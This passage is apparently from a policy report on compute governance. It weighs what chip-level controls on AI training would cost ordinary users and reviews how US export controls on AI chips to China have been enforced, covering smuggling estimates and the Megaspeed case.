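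A regulator can also change those odds by narrowing the pool of jobs before running any classifier. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests looking only at customers whose clusters are big enough for frontier training, asking them what they're doing, and using the classifier to check their answers. If that left 1,000 jobs, including all 100 undeclared training runs, the original 95 per cent test would flag 95 of those runs and 45 of the 900 other jobs, so about two-thirds of the flagged jobs would be undeclared training runs. The size cutoff would miss a developer who had split a run among many small sites.

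## The cost to ordinary computing

These controls burden innocent customers whenever a classifier mistakes their work for secret AI training. Even when a control works perfectly, people have to fill in forms, wait for permits or run slower chips. The total burden depends mainly on how many machines a rule covers.

| Control | Who is affected | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs and clusters | At most 15 companies, by the Commerce Department's 2024 count | Staff time, but no work has to wait |
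| Location checks on exported data-centre chips | American exporters and their foreign customers | Some sales, and time spent on audits and licences |
| Expiring licences on all data-centre accelerators | Cloud companies and their customers, universities, hospitals, weather services, banks, film studios | Some speed, and all work on a chip whenever its permit fails |
| Signed code on every programmable accelerator | All of these, plus gamers, students and hobbyists | The use of any program that nobody has approved yet |

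If a control slowed $100 billion worth of accelerators by even 1 per cent, their owners would lose $1 billion of capacity. Officials have estimated how much paperwork some proposals would require, and engineers have measured some of the slowdown, but no one has published an estimate of how many programs people would not write because getting approval was too much trouble.

### Reports from the largest developers

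In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports and estimated that they would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). The department thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-funded technology companies, and expected no significant effect on small organisations. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, calculated that the 5,000 hours came to about 333 a year per company.

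A year of reports would take 333 hours and cost about $52,000 at $157 an hour, the rate the department used for lawyers' time in its cloud proposal. That would add 0.005 per cent to the cost of the chips in the 32,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, which is about $1.1 billion. If the department had underestimated the work by a factor of 100, the reports would still add only about 0.5 per cent.

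SIIA nevertheless called quarterly reporting a significant operational burden. CCIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer officials' questions. Both are trade associations for technology companies, so they had an interest in a lighter rule. Annual reporting would save each company very little money, and a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports.

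ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting could burden open-source projects more than others, since it's often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model. This is a real legal difficulty, but few open projects could have been affected in 2024, because reaching the threshold would have taken about 69 million H100-hours. More would be affected later if computing became cheaper and the threshold stayed the same.

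### Identity checks on cloud customers

The January 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have affected many more companies, and the Commerce Department didn't know how many. Its low estimate was 25 cloud companies. Its high estimate was 1,837 because it included every American telecommunications reseller, although most don't sell cloud computing. The estimated annual cost therefore ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million.

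Even the high figure could be too low for the biggest companies. The department assumed that checking a new foreign account would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that no company would open more than 1,000 such accounts a year. A company that opened a million would spend $39 million at that rate, although it would probably automate most of the work.

For a small company, most of the cost would be fixed. Under the department's higher assumptions, each company would spend about $45,000 a year on writing its identification programme, keeping it up to date and certifying it. That is about $450 per customer for a company with 100 new foreign customers, and 45 cents for one with 100,000. The department considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea because it thought unregulated access through even a small company could let attackers threaten the whole network.

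Customers would also have had more work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected foreign customers to face more detailed questions about their ownership and use of the service. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, warned that the proposal also covered proxy services, domain-name services and the networks that deliver web pages quickly around the world. A foreign shop that wanted a faster website might therefore have had to prove its identity under a rule partly meant to find AI developers. Both law firms sell advice on such rules, but the breadth they described comes from the proposal's own definition. The department's estimate covers the cloud companies' time but leaves out the customers' time and any customers who would have given up.

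### Location checks and lost exports

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, examined the committee's version of the Chip Security Act in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). CBO estimated that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It didn't estimate what exporters would spend on location checks or audits. Exporters of these chips already need a licence that the government is free to refuse, so CBO doesn't count new licence conditions as a legal mandate.

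No other published estimate fills this gap. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required features "complex, costly, and unproven", and the June 2026 text posted by the House Rules Committee would direct the Commerce Department to analyse their potential cost. The estimates given earlier for a worldwide system of ping servers are at most $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the chips' value. Auditing data centres would cost more because people have to travel to them.

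Buyers would also lose time if officials fell behind on licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that experts were worried about staff shortages in export control and their effect on American chip companies. A foreign hospital that needs a licence cannot use the chips it has ordered until officials approve the sale.

Lost exports could cost far more than the checks, but the best-known figures measure the effect of refusing sales, not of selling chips with a location check. Nvidia reported that a licence requirement introduced for its H20 chip in April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it couldn't use, and prevented another $2.5 billion of sales that quarter. In a 2020 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the consultancy BCG forecast that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue and 18 percentage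 points of world market share. Nvidia and the association both had an interest in looser rules. Restrictions since 2020 have stopped short of a complete break, so BCG's forecast remains untested. American companies still made about half of the world's chip sales in 2024.

There is some evidence that on-chip controls could put off buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip. But China also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, so it's hard to know how many sales Nvidia lost because of the proposed tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, argues that location features would also create security weaknesses in the chips. If the center is right,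 honest owners would bear that risk too, though its size would depend on the design.

### Licences on every data-centre accelerator

A licence requirement for all data-centre accelerators would affect everyone who uses them, including customers who never see the chips. Hospitals use them to read scans, and weather services to prepare forecasts. Slower computing and failed permits could be a bigger burden than the security circuits, which would take up little of the chip.

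Nobody has measured the slowdown from a licence, because no complete system exists. The closest measurements come from confidential computing, which encrypts much of a chip's traffic, as some of the guarded designs would:

| Work | Chips | Speed lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Running two language models | One H100 | 15 and 17.5 per cent |
| Running a language model, with well-tuned software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5 to 3 per cent |
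| Running language models, with standard software or unsuitable settings | B200s | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13 per cent |

The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which reports gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent. Those figures divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. Measured against normal speed, the losses are 15 and 17.5 per cent. The researchers, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, recommend setting aside 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

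The B200 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. In confidential mode, the chip does arithmetic as fast as usual, but the computer has to encrypt its commands to the chip, and the chips have to encrypt their messages to one another. Each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, a program sent about 181 small commands per step, and the step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the programmers recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single command, confidential mode added only 4 per cent. The paper comes from Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the technology slows computing little, but it also reports the large slowdowns for training and untuned software.

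If every chip in a $100 billion stock were training models and slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, the owners would lose capacity worth $10 billion to $13 billion. A weather model would probably slow similarly, because its chips also exchange data constantly, but neither study tested one. A plain meter that checked a permit once a week should slow a chip much less, since it wouldn't need to encrypt anything between checks. O'Gara and colleagues want more research to make sure that such components don't interfere with AI training, but that leaves open how they would affect other computing.

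The cost of failed permits is harder to predict. If owners replace $100 billion of accelerators every four years, each day of use is worth about $68 million, so a one-day failure at the licensing authority could waste that much. The loss would be greater for anyone with a deadline, such as weather forecasters, whose forecasts are useless if they arrive a day late.

Expiry dates have caused similar failures before. On 12 August 2008, companies running a new version of VMware's server software couldn't start their virtual machines because VMware had accidentally left an expiry date in the code. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain for most of a day. Nobody in either case had broken a rule or attacked anything. Permits that overlapped by several days would prevent many such failures, but they would also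 weaken control over stolen chips.

Renewing licences would again cost small owners more per chip. Suppose that renewing a weekly licence took two hours of an employee's time, however many chips the owner had. At $118 an hour, the Commerce Department's figure for a manager, renewals would cost about $12,300 a year. That is 4.5 per cent of the chips' price every year for a university with one eight-chip server, but about a thousandth of 1 per cent for the 32,000-chip cluster. Automatic renewal would remove most of this difference, but a small laboratory would still need someone who could fix it when it failed.

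### Signed code on every programmable chip

A signed-code rule that included gaming cards would cover tens of millions of new machines every year. Many of their owners have never trained an AI model, but they all run programs on their cards. A video game, for example, sends the card small programs called shaders, which calculate light and colour. The driver translates them for that card on the player's computer, so the publisher can't sign the finished version in advance. The authority could let the driver sign the code it translates, but the driver would then also sign any code an AI developer gave it.

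The rule would most affect people who write new programs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming cards, using GPU code he had written himself. Its success persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. In 2020 volunteers lent their home computers and graphics cards to Folding@home to simulate proteins from the new coronavirus, and together the machines passed 10^18 operations per second. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step of language models on a GPU, and developers soon used it widely. An authority might have approved all three projects, but their developers would have had to apply before anyone knew whether the ideas worked.

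A rule that stopped AlexNet in 2012 would also have stopped a great deal of harmless research. Supporters of strict limits could reply that AlexNet led to the systems that now worry them, but an authority at the time had no reason to expect that.

The delay would depend on whether an automatic service or an official checked the code. A programmer who tries 40 new versions a day would wait 20 minutes a day if an automatic service signed each one in 30 seconds. If an official needed two days to review each version, trying 40 a day would be impossible. As a rough illustration, if the rule took ten hours a year from each of a million programmers, and their time was worth $100 an hour, it would cost $1 billion a year. That figure leaves out projects that people would abandon, and nobody knows how many there would be.

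Apple reduces this burden on Macs. Its servers automatically scan programs that developers want to distribute, usually within minutes, but programmers can run their own work on their own machines without waiting. An AI rule would have to limit this exemption, because a company training a forbidden model also writes its own programs. The rule could let unsigned code run only on a small number of linked chips. That would spare most students and hobbyists, and there would then be little reason for the rule to cover gaming cards.

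A signing system can also fail for everyone at once. In May 2019 a certificate that Mozilla used to verify Firefox add-ons expired, and the browser disabled nearly all of its users' add-ons, including ones that protected their privacy. Mozilla could send out a repair quickly because the browser still worked. A graphics card that rejected every program might leave its owner without the working screen needed to install a repair.

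### Small users and large companies

A company with its own engineers could reduce the slowdown from some controls in ways that a small user couldn't. The B200 chip lost about 3 per cent of its speed with tuned software and more than 30 per cent with standard software. In confidential mode, Nvidia also turns off its tools for timing individual GPU programs, because they could reveal protected data. A student trying to find out why a program was slow would therefore have less help, even though the program would need more work.

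Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of how fixed costs affect competition. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market among the remaining suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers. Privacy rules differ from chip licences in many ways, but the study shows that a rule can favour large companies even when it doesn't refer to company size.

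Universities would feel a slowdown directly because their grants are fixed. A laboratory whose chips ran 10 per cent slower would do 10 per cent fewer experiments or buy computing time elsewhere. Open-source programmers would also be unable to use their own modified drivers if a rule required signed ones.

On-chip verification might also help small developers. In the essay published by IFP, one of FlexHEG's designers argues that it would simplify compliance, because a developer could prove that a model had passed a test without handing the model to an auditor. The designer compares this to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage. A start-up without a reputation would gain more from such proof than a company that customers already trust. The argument is plausible, but the designer has an interest in the technology, and the saving is hard to estimate without a mature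 prototype.

### The limits on exporting encryption

The United States has already restricted a technology that ordinary people and companies needed. Until 1996 it regulated most strong encryption as a weapon. From 1992 a company could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, produced a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weak encryption for everyone else.

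The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, warned that the limits could cause American companies to lose $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1996 an expert committee of the National Research Council, which unlike the industry group's members had no products to sell, found the loss hard to calculate but thought it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

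In January 2000 the US government let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single review. Nobody seems to have measured the total loss, and the rules changed too early to test the larger forecast properly. American companies still dominated the software industry in 2000, so any damage hadn't ended their lead.

Some encryption work had moved abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates, which sold encryption software, counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay in Australia, and it became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. Debian, a free operating system, kept its encryption software in a separate archive outside the United States. People who wanted strong encryption could get it, but American programmers had difficulty contributing. AI chips are much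 harder to move than software because few companies can make them, so buyers would have fewer ways around a similar rule.

The most lasting cost, which the industry's sales forecasts didn't include, was a security weakness. Programmers had built support for weak export keys into web software and left it there after the law changed. In March 2015, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring those keys, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that tricked browsers and servers into using them. About a quarter of encrypted web servers still accepted them. A licensing circuit could leave a similar weakness in chips long after a government had abandoned the licence, and owners couldn't remove it with an update.

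### The copy-protection bill of 2002

On 21 March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill that would have required copy protection in any hardware or software that could copy, convert or display copyrighted works in digital form, which included nearly all digital devices. Electronics companies, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would have chosen one, and nobody could then have sold a new device without it.

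Film studios supported the bill. They argued that they couldn't safely offer high-quality films online without such protection, and that without those films people would have less reason to buy fast internet connections. Computer companies opposed it. Leslie Vadasz of Intel told a Senate committee that bringing regulators into product design would do lasting damage to innovation and investment. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, published a list of devices that the wording seemed to cover, including a singing toy fish.

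Congress never voted on the bill, so Intel's prediction of the damage it would do was never tested. The studios' forecast turned out to be poor, since fast internet connections spread without the bill, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007 with copy protection it had agreed with the studios. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission ordered a narrower form of protection for digital televisions, but a court struck down the order in May 2005, before it took effect.

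The studios got much of what they wanted from a few services and devices, without a rule for every computer. That supports limiting AI controls to data-centre chips. But the comparison is imperfect, because the studios could tolerate some illegal copying, while a government trying to prevent a catastrophe might not be able to accept even one secret training run.

### How AI demand raises the price of ordinary hardware

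Ordinary users are already paying for AI's growth through higher memory prices. Data centres and home computers compete for memory chips from the same few manufacturers. In its December 2025 report *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, the market research company IDC blamed demand from AI data centres for a shortage it called unprecedented. By 2026 those data centres were on course to take 70 per cent of the world's high-end DRAM output, according to IDC figures reported by TechSpot. DRAM is the main working memory in computers.

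Memory and storage prices rose very quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned 369 per cent more than a year earlier but shipped only about 4 per cent more, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) sampled product listings for *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* and found that a typical 32-gigabyte set of the current type of memory cost 363 per cent more in shops in September 2026 than a year before. The average price of a large solid-state drive had more than doubled.

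Whole devices became more expensive too. IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 18.3 per cent more in 2026 and that prices were unlikely to return to their 2025 level. In June, it expected no meaningful relief before the end of 2027 (IDC, 2026). Buyers waited or did without. PC shipments in the second quarter fell from 71.7 million to 68.2 million (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), and by October they were down 20 per cent in 12 months (Hale, 2026).

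Graphics cards also need memory, and *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) links their soaring prices to the DRAM shortage. Card and memory prices kept rising in November even though AI and chip companies had lost trillions of dollars in market value since early October, according to *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026). *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that servers with a lot of memory but no AI accelerators had tripled in price, and that some makers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts.

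A limit on AI computing could ease this shortage if it made companies buy fewer chips. If AI data centres bought a tenth less high-end DRAM, their share of the output would fall from 70 to 63 per cent. Everyone else's share would rise from 30 to 37 per cent, an increase of nearly a quarter. Prices would probably fall, but there is no published estimate of how much. Factories would need time to switch from the special memory in AI accelerators to the kind that PCs use. Burke and colleagues also blame the manufacturers for committing more of their output to a few large customers under long contracts, and those contracts would still apply.

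Most of the controls proposed so far wouldn't reduce purchases in this way. A reporting duty or a location check lets a company buy as many chips as before. A limit on training alone might have little effect on purchases, because most AI computing goes to running finished models. A pause on building data centres, like the one Senator Sanders proposed in March 2026, would affect demand much more directly.

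A control that slowed accelerators could even make the shortage worse. If every chip lost 10 per cent of its speed, companies would need about 11 per cent more chips to do the same work, and each extra chip would need memory.

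## What export-control enforcement shows

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, and no other government has tried to control access to AI compute on this scale. Exporters need a Commerce Department licence to ship covered chips to Chinese customers. This requirement shuts most of Nvidia's data-centre products out of China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), and Nvidia has told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from the country. Beijing also discourages purchases.

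### What the controls rely on after a sale

Once a company in Singapore or Malaysia has legally bought a server, the export control depends on the buyer's promises, the seller's checks, and occasional visits by officials, because nothing in the chip enforces it.

If officials suspect a customer, they can cut it off in two main ways. They can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before shipping to that customer. Or they can put the customer on the Entity List, a public blacklist that applies to every American supplier. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department usually refuses licences to sell to listed companies, which also struggle to get spare parts and updates for machines they already run.

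Smugglers can prepare for inspections. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned that one was coming and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Allen also cited interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of completing a deal worth more than $100 million.

### How many chips got through

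CNAS (2023) forecast in October that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if enforcement funding stayed about the same. CNAS (2025) gave a much higher estimate for 2024, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 per cent.

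Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) borrows this method from CNAS. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a figure close to the CNAS median:

75 sellers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips

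The lowest values for the number of sellers and sales per seller give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million. The number of sellers is better known, since newspaper reporters found more than 70 in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 in another. Sales per seller are much less certain, because many sellers offered a few dozen chips a month while one described a single order of 2,000.

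Epoch AI also makes a separate estimate from the export side. It adds up the diversions publicly alleged in 2024 and 2025, allows for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up the result to include undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, the implied total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

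| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions would affect all three.

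CSIS cites a larger figure of more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets. That figure probably includes legal sales of the H20, since China imported almost $18 billion worth before the April 2025 licence requirement.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. It is less than half the capacity of Colossus 2, but roughly a third of China's total. If the true number is near the top of the range, smugglers brought in more AI computing capacity than China bought legally and produced domestically combined.

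### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, was for a time one of Nvidia's bigger customers. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

The missing 50,000 GPUs would be more than enough for the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples. Most of them seem to be Blackwells, which are faster than H100s, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. A gap in an inventory doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can be in transit or in a warehouse. In Epoch AI's model, it's possible that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

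American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue.

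The Commerce Department didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. It added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Nvidia's block applied only to Nvidia, so until the listing Megaspeed could look for other American suppliers. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about the company (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly pointed to Commerce as the department in charge of the list. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on it for months.

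Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export law and hadn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He blamed buyers several sales removed from Nvidia.

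Huang also said that checking is hard because servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Nvidia's staff came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in every box, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A location check wouldn't have settled the matter either while the servers were switched off.

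Five days after the hearing, prosecutors unsealed an indictment connecting Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. They allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, used his own companies to hide who was buying, and coordinated shipments to China. Some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors also say that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed, according to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

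The indictment charges three men but not Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing. The company says it complies with all American and local laws on shipping advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Prosecutors haven't accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

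The new charges also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate may count some chips twice. Its list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. When Epoch AI compiled the list in April 2026, those two cases appeared to involve separate sales. If the 1,000 servers had eight GPUs each, about 8,000 chips could have been counted twice. That overlap is small, but a trial could show that it is larger, or that fewer chips reached China than prosecutors believe.

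### Other prosecutions

The Super Micro case is the largest so far. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Workers at a logistics firm then moved many of them into unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Over three weeks in April and May 2025, the defendants allegedly diverted servers worth about $510 million, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, half the number in the example cluster.

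The other cases on Epoch AI's list are much smaller:

| Case | Chips | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, California | About 80,000, mostly B200s and H200s | Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial; a broker signed a plea agreement; two defendants are fugitives |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | About 15,600 H100s | Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
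| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |

Singapore's prosecutors relied on fraud law because Singapore doesn't enforce American export rules as such. They allege that the men misled suppliers about who would use the servers. There is even less legal basis for a case inside China, where selling smuggled American chips is legal.

Prosecution also takes time. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that three people in another case allegedly began planning in mid-2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. They were indicted in 2026. Criminal cases can punish smugglers and deter others, but a chip that reached China in 2024 could have been used in training runs for years before the case reached court.

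### The enforcers

The Bureau of Industry and Security had between 500 and 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2025. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly cost 13 times that budget. The bureau also has to enforce controls on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts, and on sales to Russia and Iran as well as China.

In the early 2020s, the US export-control agency carried out somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Only about a dozen of its export control officers worked abroad, and just one covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the chips in the largest cases allegedly passed. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, more than double its 2025 budget.

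CSIS wants the bureau to post more officers in transit countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and to share more intelligence with allies. It argues that features built into chips can't replace this kind of investigation. The Megaspeed case partly supports that view, since the suspicions came from investigators and Nvidia's own visits. But it also shows that more inspectors would solve only part of the problem, because officials already suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and the long delay came afterwards, while the government decided whether to list it.

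Besides the Chip Security Act, with its checks for diverted chips, Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which members of both parties support. As introduced in December 2025, the latter bill would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. That would tighten control over legal exports but do little about smugglers, who don't apply for licences.

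### Whether the controls work

Critics can point to the amount of smuggling, which tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 on Epoch AI's median estimates. CSIS concludes that controls "can delay but not decisively block" China's progress, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built competitive models with a mix of chips bought before the restrictions, restricted imports and smuggled hardware.

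Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The smuggling estimates don't include this use.

Supporters can reply that the right comparison is with what China would have bought without controls. Nobody knows that number, but it can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, and smuggling raised that to about 1.9 million. In 2023 Nvidia said that China had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had a fifth of the world's AI computing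 capacity, matching the low end of that range, it would have had about 4.4 million.

On those numbers, smuggling made up for only about a fifth of the difference between 1.2 million and 4.4 million chips. The calculation probably overstates the effect of the controls, because American companies have spent so heavily on AI that China's share might have fallen anyway. It also counts sales that Beijing discouraged as an effect of the American rules. Even so, it is hard to believe that Chinese companies would have bought so few chips if they could have ordered them freely.

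Prices also suggest that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the chips for the example cluster would cost $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion instead of $1.1 billion. A large company could afford this, but few companies would pay that much if they could buy the same chips legally.

The controls seem to have reduced China's total computing capacity, which was much of their purpose, but they look far less effective at preventing any particular training run. Most smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers, since one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300. But one buyer who gathered a twentieth of Epoch AI's median total could fill the example cluster. Controls can slow a rival despite that much leakage, but they can't stop everyone from training a dangerous model.

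Better tracking would probably reduce the leakage. For example, a registry of chips and owners might have revealed the difference between Megaspeed's imports and its inventory earlier. But tracking wouldn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be. It also can't make officials act on what they learn. Lack of tracking therefore explains only part of the leakage, and the delay over Megaspeed had other causes too.

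### Domestic licences and locks on chips

Export-control cases don't test a system for licensing AI training inside the United States. Smugglers succeed by moving chips to a country where American courts have little power, and a domestic developer with a 41-megawatt data centre can't easily do the same. Inspectors could visit the site and courts could seize the equipment, which should make a domestic rule easier to enforce. But export officials mainly need to know who has a chip, while officials enforcing a training licence would also need to know what the chip was doing, month after month. Export cases provide almost no evidence about how well a government could do that.

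Smugglers also haven't had to defeat a control built into a chip, because the chips they moved didn't need a permit to run and didn't have to prove their location. Buyers already pay about $17,000 to $34,000 above an H100's launch price, so a trade in unlocked chips could still be profitable if unlocking a stolen or smuggled chip cost less than that.

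## Chips already sold, chips made elsewhere, and the treaties proposed to cover them

A control built into new American chips doesn't affect chips already sold, or chips from makers that aren't subject to American law. Someone facing a locked chip could look for an older or foreign one instead of trying to break the lock.

### How long old chips would matter

Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in a 2024 report, which Ansari cites, that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. If chip firms began in January 2027, metered chips would first go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Firmware updates could add simpler controls, such as location checks, to existing chips sooner, but only if owners installed them.

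Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. When sales grow this steadily, the total sold to date doubles at about the same pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar rate for the total, which grew 2.6-fold in a year. Three years after a mandate, and ignoring chips that owners had retired, the chips sold before it would make up this share of all computing power:

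1 ÷ 2^(36 months ÷ 9 months) = 1/16

The result depends heavily on growth continuing:

| Time since the mandate | Share not covered if the total doubles every nine months | Share not covered if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 40% | 71% |
| Three years | 6% | 35% |
| Four years | 2.5% | 25% |

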